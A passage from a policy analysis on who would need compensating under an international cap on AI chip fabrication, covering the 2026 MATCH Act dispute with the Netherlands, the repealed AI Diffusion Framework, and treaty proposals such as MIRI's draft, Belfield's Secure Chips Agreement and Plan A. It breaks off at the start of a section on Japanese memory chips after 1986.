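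Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill, called the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), in April 2026. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines for China. If they failed to, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, a threat that went unspoken in 2023.

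The MATCH Act would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do, and would also stop companies from servicing machines already in China (repairs, software updates and training). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The loss might be smaller while the shortage lasts, because ASML could sell some of the machines to other customers, though it couldn't do the same with the servicing.

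Servicing also matters for a cap, because installed machines run much worse without ASML's engineers. Gore-Langton warns that halting maintenance in China could stall a large part of global chip production. A treaty body could use the same power more narrowly, by withdrawing service from a factory that broke its quota. The Netherlands would then have leverage over existing factories and could charge more for its consent.

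The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act more strongly than anything Washington asked for in 2023, at least in public. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO in November that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that losing access to the company's machines would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own faster. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing with President Macron in Paris, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

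At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in opposing the US chip export control bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake, since two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML with key parts. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Several ministers raised the bill directly with the US trade representative, who had joined by video.

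By early December the MATCH Act had cleared a committee and an important vote was approaching. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. He also plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026).

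### Would pressure work for a cap?

Washington has won the cooperation of other chip-producing states through a lot of diplomacy, and has spent very little money. Within nine months of its first controls, two of these states had written new restrictions on some of their most successful companies. South Korean firms also cooperated, and Taiwan promised a large investment. ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, though sales there would have been very profitable. A fund that paid generously for consent might therefore be buying cooperation that Washington could get for free.

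But export controls only restricted whom producers could sell to. ASML's sales to China will probably fall by €1–2 billion in 2026, while its total sales rise by about €12 billion, because chipmakers elsewhere want every machine it can build. A cap would restrict sales to those customers too. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If sales grew as fast as capacity, ASML's annual sales would be roughly €30 billion higher by 2028 than in 2026. Some of the added machines would make chips for phones and cars, which a cap would not affect, but even if only half of the growth depended on AI, a cap would cost ASML well over one and a half times its expected 2026 sales to China. The Netherlands has gathered half a dozen governments to defend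 those China sales, and would presumably fight harder to prevent a larger loss.

Pressure also requires a state willing to apply it. Washington used its legal power to try to beat a rival. A cap would bind American companies too, and no other state has anything like the foreign direct product rule to use against the United States. Unless an American government wanted the cap for its own reasons, the threats that moved The Hague and Tokyo would be unavailable or would be used to oppose the cap.

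The strongest reason to pay may be enforcement. A producer state that resents a cap can stay in it but send too few inspectors, accept doubtful paperwork, or classify an AI chip as something else, and outsiders might not notice for years. CSIS finds that allies have not kept up with American export controls even where they have the legal power to, which is a mild version of the same problem. Washington can fairly easily threaten a government into signing, but it is much harder to threaten one into 20 years of careful inspection. Annual payments that depended on inspection results would give the producer state a reason to look for violations.

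Šefčovič complained about who decides, so part of the compensation might be a seat on the body that sets the quota, which would cost the fund nothing. A seat would probably not satisfy ASML's shareholders, but it might let a Dutch government defend the cap at home as something it had chosen.

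## What states without frontier computing have been offered

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework (also called the AI Diffusion Rule), an export control that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The framework did not cap chip fabrication, but no government has come closer to dividing AI chips among countries, and a fabrication cap would raise the same problem.

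### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Framework

Under the AI diffusion rule, the United States and 18 allies could keep buying chips without limit. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* lists the 18, which include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, so none of the main producer states faced a limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained almost entirely cut off from the chips. All other countries were in a middle tier. The rule restricted about 120 countries, including China and 17 EU members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

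A middle-tier country had several allowances, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards any national limit.
- Beyond that, the country as a whole could import about 50,000.
- The limit doubled to 100,000 if its government signed an agreement bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American policy.
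- A local company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years, on top of the national limit.

American cloud companies could also build in middle-tier countries. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in Brazil.

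The Commerce Department planned to keep a running total of chips for each country. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that chips belonging to approved companies would not count towards the total of the country where they were located. A cap with national quotas would need similar accounts, and its members would probably argue over whether to count such chips towards the host country's quota. If an American company ran 20,000 chips in Kenya, mostly for customers in Europe, Kenya could fairly object to having them counted as its share.

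The 50,000-chip limit would have constrained some countries more than others. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024 (Euronews, 2025), but most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000. The limit was sufficient for much of the commercial use in most countries, though not in India, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The poorest countries could not have afforded close to 50,000 chips.

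Importing countries also had to make concessions to get the larger allowances. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes an earlier deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The Diffusion Framework made bargains like this routine. Data centre companies seeking approved status had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Access compensation would instead pay the states that lack access.

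### Who complained, and the repeal

The loudest objections came from governments that Washington had reason to listen to. Poland was alarmed at being placed in the middle tier. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that the European Commission expressed "concern" and said Washington should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. India and Israel also complained. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry".

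In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. eNCA's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* presents this as a response to countries that said they were being shut out. It is hard to attribute much of the decision to those countries' complaints, because America's biggest chip seller also wanted the rule dropped.

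Carnegie's advice on a replacement, published the same month, suggests that some countries' complaints counted more than others'. It recommended moving Israel, Switzerland and the rest of the EU into the top tier and giving India a higher limit. For countries left in the middle tier, it recommended cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300 at first, because smugglers could set up several shell companies and collect the allowance for each. But it also wanted to give these countries a clearer route into the top tier, partly so that the policy would look less like a permanent exclusion of the Global South.

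### American chip rules in 2026

The administration took 18 months to adopt a replacement. An early draft, which leaked in March 2026, sorted buyers by order size rather than country. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced relatively light checks, and larger buyers would have needed advance approval. For orders of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

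The model for matching investment was the United Arab Emirates, which had promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Very few excluded states could do anything similar. The Chinese university's analysis concludes that the United States "captures the rents" while others use its computing power on American terms. The university has an obvious interest in saying so, but a matching investment would have been a charge for permission to buy chips, on top of their price.

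The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March. Three days later it opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of American companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, storage, models and security software. The programme may make buying simpler, but it does not provide aid.

The rule that the Commerce Department finally adopted, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the Diffusion Framework and imposes two new restrictions. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences to import advanced chips, because officials think smugglers are likely to divert them to China. Exporters anywhere also need a licence to supply a data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's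 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power in units of processing performance, which works out at only about 760 H100s.

American-owned companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file reports. A Brazilian cloud company must therefore apply for a licence, while an American competitor in the same city does not have to. Brazil can still get computing power, but will tend to rent it from foreign companies.

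Malaysia has more to bargain with than most of these countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Still, the government told its data centres to comply with the US chip rule before it had taken effect. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would also accept an American condition that US companies send chips they make there only to the United States. He refused to extend the condition to Chinese or other foreign companies, which he wants to keep investing and producing for their own markets, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries.

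### What excluded states have asked for

Developing countries make five kinds of request: money, computing time, data centres on their own soil, technology, and a vote on the rules. A single declaration may contain several of these. A fund paid for by scarcity rent could supply some of them much more easily than others.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments had proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and charitable sources. Both figures are targets for voluntary contributions, not amounts paid. Guterres's target is about 2% of what South Korea expects to have in its own future response fund in 2027.

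Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, French advisers proposed a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism for developing countries. The summit instead launched Current AI, a foundation for AI projects in the public interest, with $400 million in initial pledges. It is the most substantial of these schemes that has started, but it supports projects such as open data and software and does not compensate governments. If the proposed 1% were charged on chip sales, it would raise $600 on the hypothetical $60,000 chip, while a tax that took all of the scarcity rent would raise $30,000.

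Requests for computing time have produced mostly declarations. The official text of the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists "democratizing AI resources" as one of its seven themes. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by 21 February. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for widening affordable access to basic AI resources. According to the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR (2026), the signatories had "taken note" of the charter, a diplomatic phrase that commits them to nothing. South Korea signed the declaration, and ten months later passed a budget that kept its chip windfall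 within the country.

Governments that want local data centres have done better, provided investors expect a profit. The New Delhi summit closed with what the headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) calls a "$200 billion boost", but this was largely companies' plans to invest in India. India has engineers and more than a billion potential customers. Companies have much less reason to build in Niger, so a summit pledge of this kind would do little for that country.

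At its 2023 summit in Havana, the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, objected to technological monopolies and asked for technology transfer on better terms. For AI, this could mean anything from free models to help with building a chip industry. A cap could easily allow free models, but helping a state build a chip industry would add another factory to inspect and another state whose consent the cap might one day require.

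The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot allocate chips or set a levy. A seat on the body that ran a cap would be a much bigger concession. Producers would probably try to give excluded states a say in how to spend the fund but not in the size of the quota.

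### The Chinese offer and the American reply

An excluded state that dislikes these offers could consider the open-source AI network that Xi Jinping offered developing economies in September 2026. Hsiao describes the network as China-led, so joining it would mean depending on China instead. It might still suit a government that mainly wants cheap models and has been waiting for American licences.

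Washington was already worried about countries joining both sides. In June, 35 countries had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement", a symbolic declaration of common purpose. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to all of them. The draft says they cannot belong to both Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and China's rival framework: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the text would change first.

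The cause was Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. Kazakhstan is an excluded state because it makes no AI chips, but it has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need.

Most excluded states have less to offer, and China has few chips to supply them with. In January 2025 Carnegie noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Rhodium Group was less sure that China would remain limited to its home market. It cited reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had raised the share that were usable from 20% to 40% in a year. But Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's, and its Chinese customers want all of it. China's open models are free to download, but a country still needs chips to run them, and those chips would be expensive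 under a cap.

The offer from Beijing therefore gives excluded states some bargaining power, but probably much less than their losses would justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country loses $600 million a year in growth and cheaper services under a cap, and that joining the Chinese network would recover $100 million of this. Slightly more than $100 million a year would persuade the country to stay with the cap, while full compensation would take $600 million. For a hundred such countries, the fund would need about $10 billion a year to persuade them to stay and $60 billion to compensate them fully. Negotiators who considered only bargaining power would pay the lower sum. The fund would pay more only if producers and large buyers accepted the argument from fairness.

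Bargaining power would also vary widely between countries. Those with minerals, spare electricity or large markets could negotiate separately and get more. Countries on smuggling routes would also have leverage, because a cap would make every diverted chip more valuable and their customs officers could either help stop smuggling or ignore it. Washington currently relies on threats, warning in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion should expect import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. A fund could pay for customs inspections instead, but this would reward the countries with the worst smuggling and might encourage others to tolerate it.

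### What cash can replace

If governments capped production but let anyone buy, excluded states could use cash to buy some chips. At the hypothetical price of $60,000 per chip, Guterres's $3 billion would buy 50,000, which is the Diffusion Framework's limit for a single country. Because the total is fixed, other buyers would get fewer chips, and the extra bidding would raise the price slightly. The money would also have to cover buildings and power. A data centre with 50,000 H100s draws roughly 70 megawatts, which is a lot for a small national grid.

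Cash is much less useful if governments limit how many chips a country can buy. Under the Diffusion Framework, a middle-tier country could not have exceeded its limit without American approval, however much money it had. Sellers ration chips too. TSMC keeps capacity for long-standing customers, so a new buyer with UN funding would have to wait behind them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for states to join AI agreements. It probably is for the few excluded states that hope to train large models.

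A reserved quota could help excluded states more than cash. Suppose the cap's members set aside 50,000 chips a year for them at the ordinary price of $30,000. The buyers would pay $1.5 billion, and the fund would give up $1.5 billion in rent. A cash grant of $1.5 billion would cost the fund the same but would not guarantee that anyone sold them the chips. However, a country without enough electricity might leave its chips idle or quietly resell them, perhaps to someone the cap was meant to keep out. Reserving time on computers elsewhere would be safer, but the host country could cut off access in a dispute.

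For most excluded states, the larger loss would be cheap access to AI, and cash can make up for much of that. A health ministry that wants a model to help nurses read X-rays needs a subscription, an internet connection and trained staff, but no chips of its own. A fund could pay for all three. In countries where only about a quarter of people are online, the connection might be worth more than the model.

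Cash would be a poor substitute for experience. Engineers learn to run large clusters by running them, and a country that spent 15 years renting computing power would have few people who could build its own clusters when the cap ended. It would also have little practice checking whether foreign models were safe for its hospitals or army. A fund could pay for engineers to train abroad, though some would stay there.

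## What proposed AI agreements give producers and outsiders

Governments have mostly offered excluded states declarations and permission to buy chips. Researchers outside government have drafted much fuller agreements, which have to deal with both the states that could block a limit and the states it would leave behind. The main ones are a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI; a "Secure Chips Agreement" from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield; and Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They mainly limit things other than chip fabrication, which greatly affects how much money there would be to share.

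### MIRI's limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) proposes a halt, possibly for decades, to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The agreement would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and be monitored. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could go on using existing models.

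Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s in one place outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The United States and China would have to agree first, and would be the initial members of an executive council that ran the agreement. Other states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join later, though Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly. A possible seat is all their main text offers a state for being a producer. They accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry but don't propose compensating ASML or TSMC.

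A seat might partly satisfy the Dutch, who object to American chip rules partly because they were not consulted. Giving Taiwan a seat would be much harder, because China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be unlikely to sit with it on a council of states. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a chip treaty could perhaps do the same. Otherwise the United States would have to negotiate on Taiwan's behalf and might keep some of what it obtained.

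Most other countries would be asked to join later. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging them with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions if that fails. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They want every country to join because they estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. This gives bargaining power to a country with a serious AI company, such as France, but hardly any to a country without one, such as Niger.

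### Chips for states that follow the rules

Belfield would turn today's export controls into something closer to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. An international agency would check how each state regulates its most advanced AI, and only states that passed could import advanced chips. The agency would start with a registry that gave every chip a unique number, then add random audits of who held the chips, and later rely on controls built into the hardware. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59.

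Excluded states would get a right to buy chips, and any state could in principle qualify by regulating well. This improves on the Diffusion Framework, where a country's place depended heavily on its relations with Washington. But a poor country that passed every inspection would still pay the full price. Belfield's agency would also promote access and benefit-sharing, which might help, depending on its budget.

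Producers would keep their sales to compliant states and lose the rest. Belfield sees governments' worries about national security as what drives AI regulation, which suggests that a producer might join without payment if it were worried enough. It could still prefer that another country's companies bore the cost. He also proposes a US-led public-private project in which allies would train frontier models together. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be natural candidates, and a place in that project could be worth more to them than payment.

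Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes a similar bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips from states that undermined the arrangement. Sharing is one of the central commitments, so the chip-producing allies would be among the donors.

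### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which tells a year-by-year story of the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this story, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones (by the project's estimate, they could trace 98.5%), and move them all into data centres that both sides could inspect. They would then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together.

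Alexander expects no trouble from the producers. He writes that the firms that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that the two powers would "simply tell" them whom to supply. He stresses that these are his own opinions, and the project's team wants the agreement eventually to include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. Still, the Netherlands has rallied five other EU governments against an American bill that threatens only its sales to China. It seems optimistic to expect less resistance to a larger demand made jointly with Beijing.

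Other countries would join as observers with almost no voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth that AI later produced. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. In a second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he describes a firmer promise, in which middle powers receive a share of computing power as a condition of joining. He doesn't give the size of the share or define "middle power".

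He repeats the project's forecast that in 2035 about ten AI companies, spread across three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Two of those countries would presumably be the United States and China, leaving one to four others. Companies would have to publish their research methods, so anyone with enough chips could build a comparable model. Japan might be able to do this, but Kenya would more likely buy AI services from companies elsewhere.

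| Proposal | What it limits | Who must consent | What producers get | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | Size of training runs, and some AI research | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | Possibly a council seat | Security and access to AI infrastructure, or sanctions if they refuse |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Which states may import advanced chips | The US and other chip suppliers | Sales to compliant states, and perhaps a place in an allied AI project | The right to buy chips if they regulate AI |
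| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | How capable AI may be, and where chips go | The US and China | Nothing specific | Data centres, access to models, a share of computing power and wealth, almost no vote |

### Why there is no fund to divide

MIRI's main text, Belfield's outline and Alexander's two essays rely on access, pressure or shared fear. None of these accounts describes a fund of chip rents, let alone how to divide one between producers and excluded states.

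One explanation is that most of these limits would create little scarcity rent. A fabrication cap restricts supply, whereas MIRI's agreement would mainly reduce demand, because nobody could use chips to train frontier models. Suppose this cut the price of the hypothetical chip from $30,000 to $25,000. The producer would earn $5,000 less on each chip, with no rent to compensate it. (The price might not fall if people wanted many more chips to run existing models.) Belfield's agreement would also lower the price slightly, by turning some buyers away.

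A proposal can therefore leave producers with a bigger loss than a fabrication cap would, and with less money available to make up for it.

Plan A is harder to classify. Alexander guesses that registration and inspections would raise chip prices by a few percent, and that the normal fall in the price of computing, about 30% a year, would soon outweigh the increase. A 3% increase on a $30,000 chip is $900, most of which would pay for compliance and would not be rent. The world would also keep building data centres.

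Later in the story, however, countries limit the growth of computing power through cap-and-trade, a system in which governments issue a fixed number of permits that holders can sell. If a permit for one chip sold for $30,000 (an invented price), a country that received 10,000 permits could sell them all for $300 million or use them to install its own chips. Excluded states could collect scarcity rent this way without anyone setting up a fund. But they would first have to be given permits, which producers and large buyers would also want.

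In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, a contributor to the scenario says they would rely more on limiting chips. They describe a "Plan A*" that would severely restrict the supply of computing power but allow research on better algorithms to continue, and they think this could often buy 15 to 30 years. Of these ideas, Plan A* is the closest to a fabrication cap, and it would probably generate large rents every year. The contributor doesn't discuss in the comment who would get them.

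Plan A would use economic growth to fund payments to people. In Alexander's summary, an American "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Paying it to about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion in the first year. One percent of that would be $85 billion, or 28 times the global AI fund that the UN secretary-general asked for. If AI made a country that rich, generous payments to outsiders would take a fairly small share of its wealth.

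The blogger Zvi, who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, thinks in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that its most vulnerable part is how fast it expects AI to affect the economy. Outsiders would have reason to worry too, because a share of future wealth is worth little if it comes late. A fund paid for by scarcity rent would have money from its first year. But a cap tight enough to raise a lot of money would slow the growth that Plan A counts on, so an agreement probably couldn't fully promise both a large fund and that growth.

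### What allied producers could ask for

Forethought, a research group, fears that American companies will build superintelligence first and that the United States could end up producing as much as 99% of the world's output. It wants the "middle powers", mainly democracies with influence over AI such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China. They would supply chips in return for access to frontier AI, and threaten to sell chips and equipment to China if they didn't get it.

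Money is a poor way to buy consent from a government that shares this fear. Suppose a fund offered the Netherlands $10 billion a year. That would more than cover ASML's present sales to China, but it would look small if the Dutch government expected most of the world's income to move to California soon. The same government might accept guaranteed access to the best models and no cash. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary technology would rather have the $10 billion. The price of consent therefore depends partly on forecasts about AI that the negotiators may not share.

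Some producers' threats to sell to China are much less convincing than others'. Taiwan has the most to withhold, but it relies on the United States to deter China from attacking it, so it could hardly sell China better chips. ASML relies on American parts, so Washington could block its sales. South Korea and Japan also depend on American protection.

If China joined a cap, the threat would weaken further, because Beijing would no longer be free to buy whatever the allies offered. A deal between the two largest powers could therefore reduce the payments needed to get everyone else's consent. Producers could still be slow to cooperate with inspections, so it might be worth paying them something anyway.

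### China's consent

China makes few AI chips compared with Taiwan, but a cap would still need its agreement. Otherwise, China could keep building factories while every other producer stopped expanding, and a long cap would give it time to become a rival supplier.

Plan A expects Beijing to agree because China is losing the AI race, which would make an enforced tie an improvement, and because Beijing also fears that AI is moving too fast. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Chinese leaders see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and says China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, older types of chip and much else. If Chinese leaders think their country is rising, they have little reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres to avoid a defeat they don't expect.

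One of the plan's authors replied that this would weaken the argument for China but give the United States more reason to want a deal. That seems right, but it also means that China's consent price could change quickly, rising when Chinese models catch up and falling when they drop behind, so a payment fixed for 20 years would probably be wrong within two or three.

The United States and China might fail to agree on terms even if both wanted a deal in principle. Zvi relays the commentator Yishan's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not an agreement that made American superiority permanent. If so, Zvi thinks, there may be no terms both would accept unless Washington got a lot in return. He adds, though, that agreements often look impossible until shortly before they are signed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*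 that Plan A would give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

A fabrication cap would make this problem obvious, because it would have to specify each country's share. Suppose a cap allowed a million chips a year, divided in the proportions Epoch AI estimates for the years since 2022. The United States would get 720,000 and China 100,000, the kind of deal Yishan expects China to reject. Splitting their combined total equally would give each country 410,000, so the United States would give up 310,000 chips a year.

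At the invented capped price of $60,000, China would pay $18.6 billion for those extra chips, half of it scarcity rent. Equality would make China a much larger contributor to the fund. Beijing might then ask for its own rent back as a consent payment, which would be easier to defend in Washington than a payment to China from American buyers. But the refund would not address the main American objection, which is to China having the chips.

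Scher and colleagues would forbid both countries to train frontier models, which partly avoids the question of shares because a lead in chips would matter less. They admit that this would give up the American lead in AI. Chips would still be useful for running existing models, including in armed forces, so the two countries would probably still argue about chip numbers, though with less at stake.

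Putting Washington and Beijing jointly in charge also creates a problem for other countries. The critique of Plan A quotes the plan as expecting bans on practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. It objects that this is not a decision procedure, and asks whether either power would ever let other countries cast the deciding vote. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

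In the same discussion, another commenter argued that those with the power to carry out such a plan could always agree on a version without the protections for others. Access compensation looks especially easy to drop, because the inspections would work just as well without it and the countries that would complain have very little influence.

### Threats in place of payments

Plan A relies on deterrence, not payment, to keep the United States and China in the deal. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's new computing power, an idea called mutually assured compute destruction. The two countries could make this possible by putting remote switches in the chips or by building their new data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's chips without attacking its homeland.

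This would cost a fund nothing, and it suits two rivals who would never agree to pay each other. The critique of the plan gives two reasons to doubt that it would be stable. First, whether an advance in AI was dangerous would be a matter of opinion among experts who often disagree, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Second, either country could use the threat in an unrelated quarrel. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' supply.

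Mongolia would be an excluded state paid to host data centres. It would get construction work and perhaps some computing time, but its neighbour China would plan how to destroy the data centres, which would be Mongolia's largest industry. Zvi quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms, though Zvi thinks they might if the money were good enough. Hosting fees of this kind would be a separate expense, because they would compensate the host for a risk that other excluded states would not bear.

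Threats to destroy data centres are less useful against an excluded state, which has no large ones to lose. The alternative is sanctions, which MIRI's agreement keeps in reserve. Sanctions would hurt a country that the agreement had already made worse off. They might prevent it from building a secret chip industry, but they would do little to make its customs officers look hard for smuggled chips.

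### Computing power or cash

These plans mostly offer outsiders chips, computing time or the use of models, and contain much less about money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, compares the options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). It identifies three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries' economies grow, letting them control their own technology, and winning partners for AI governance. Sharing computing power is the best way to give countries control of their own technology, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Recipient countries can use money more flexibly, but it is harder to get rich countries to agree to give it.

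The danger of sharing hardware would grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a cluster of 1,000 chips could do what would take about 243,000 of the same chips today. Chips that were harmless when the treaty began could therefore become a serious risk before they wore out. This is one reason MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as training. A fabrication cap alone would not stop the trend, so inspectors would have to monitor any hardware given to excluded states under the cap for as long as that hardware ran.

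Better algorithms could also make access to chips a weaker reason to stay in an agreement. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if countries no longer needed huge numbers of chips to build frontier AI. A state that could manage with 500 chips would lose less if expelled than one that needed 50,000.

Another reason for treaty negotiators to prefer access is that they can withdraw it. A country that takes $100 million in cash can leave the agreement a month later and keep the money, but if it has been renting computing time from a monitored data centre, the operator can cut it off the day it leaves. Monthly cash instalments would achieve some of this, but a government can save money to use after it leaves, and it can't save computing time.

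A recipient country has good reason to prefer cash rather than access to chips. Its hospitals and tax offices might come to depend on models running on someone else's chips. Under Plan A, a dispute between the United States and China could shut those chips down even if the country had followed every rule. An agreement could reduce this risk by giving public services some computing power that neither government could shut off, but both governments would then worry that someone might use it to train a forbidden model.

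Model access is easier to protect than hardware. A treaty could let each country keep copies of approved models on a few small machines of its own. Under MIRI's limits, a health ministry could run up to 16 H100s without putting them in a monitored data centre. This might be enough for many public services in a small country, and the country would still have the models if the powers quarrelled. A government that wanted to build its own models would need large clusters, which the other members would be most reluctant to hand over.

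## Japanese memory chips after 1986, when producers kept the scarcity profits

The US–Japan Semiconductor Trade Agreement of 1986, which mainly concerned dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), helped to push up DRAM prices in the late 1980s. DRAM is a computer's working memory, so every computer maker needed it, and it is the basis of today's high-bandwidth memory. Neither government set out to cap production, but Japan ended up pressing its firms to make less. The result was something like a fabrication cap without a tax, and the companies that made the chips kept the extra money.

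### From cheap chips to a limit on supply

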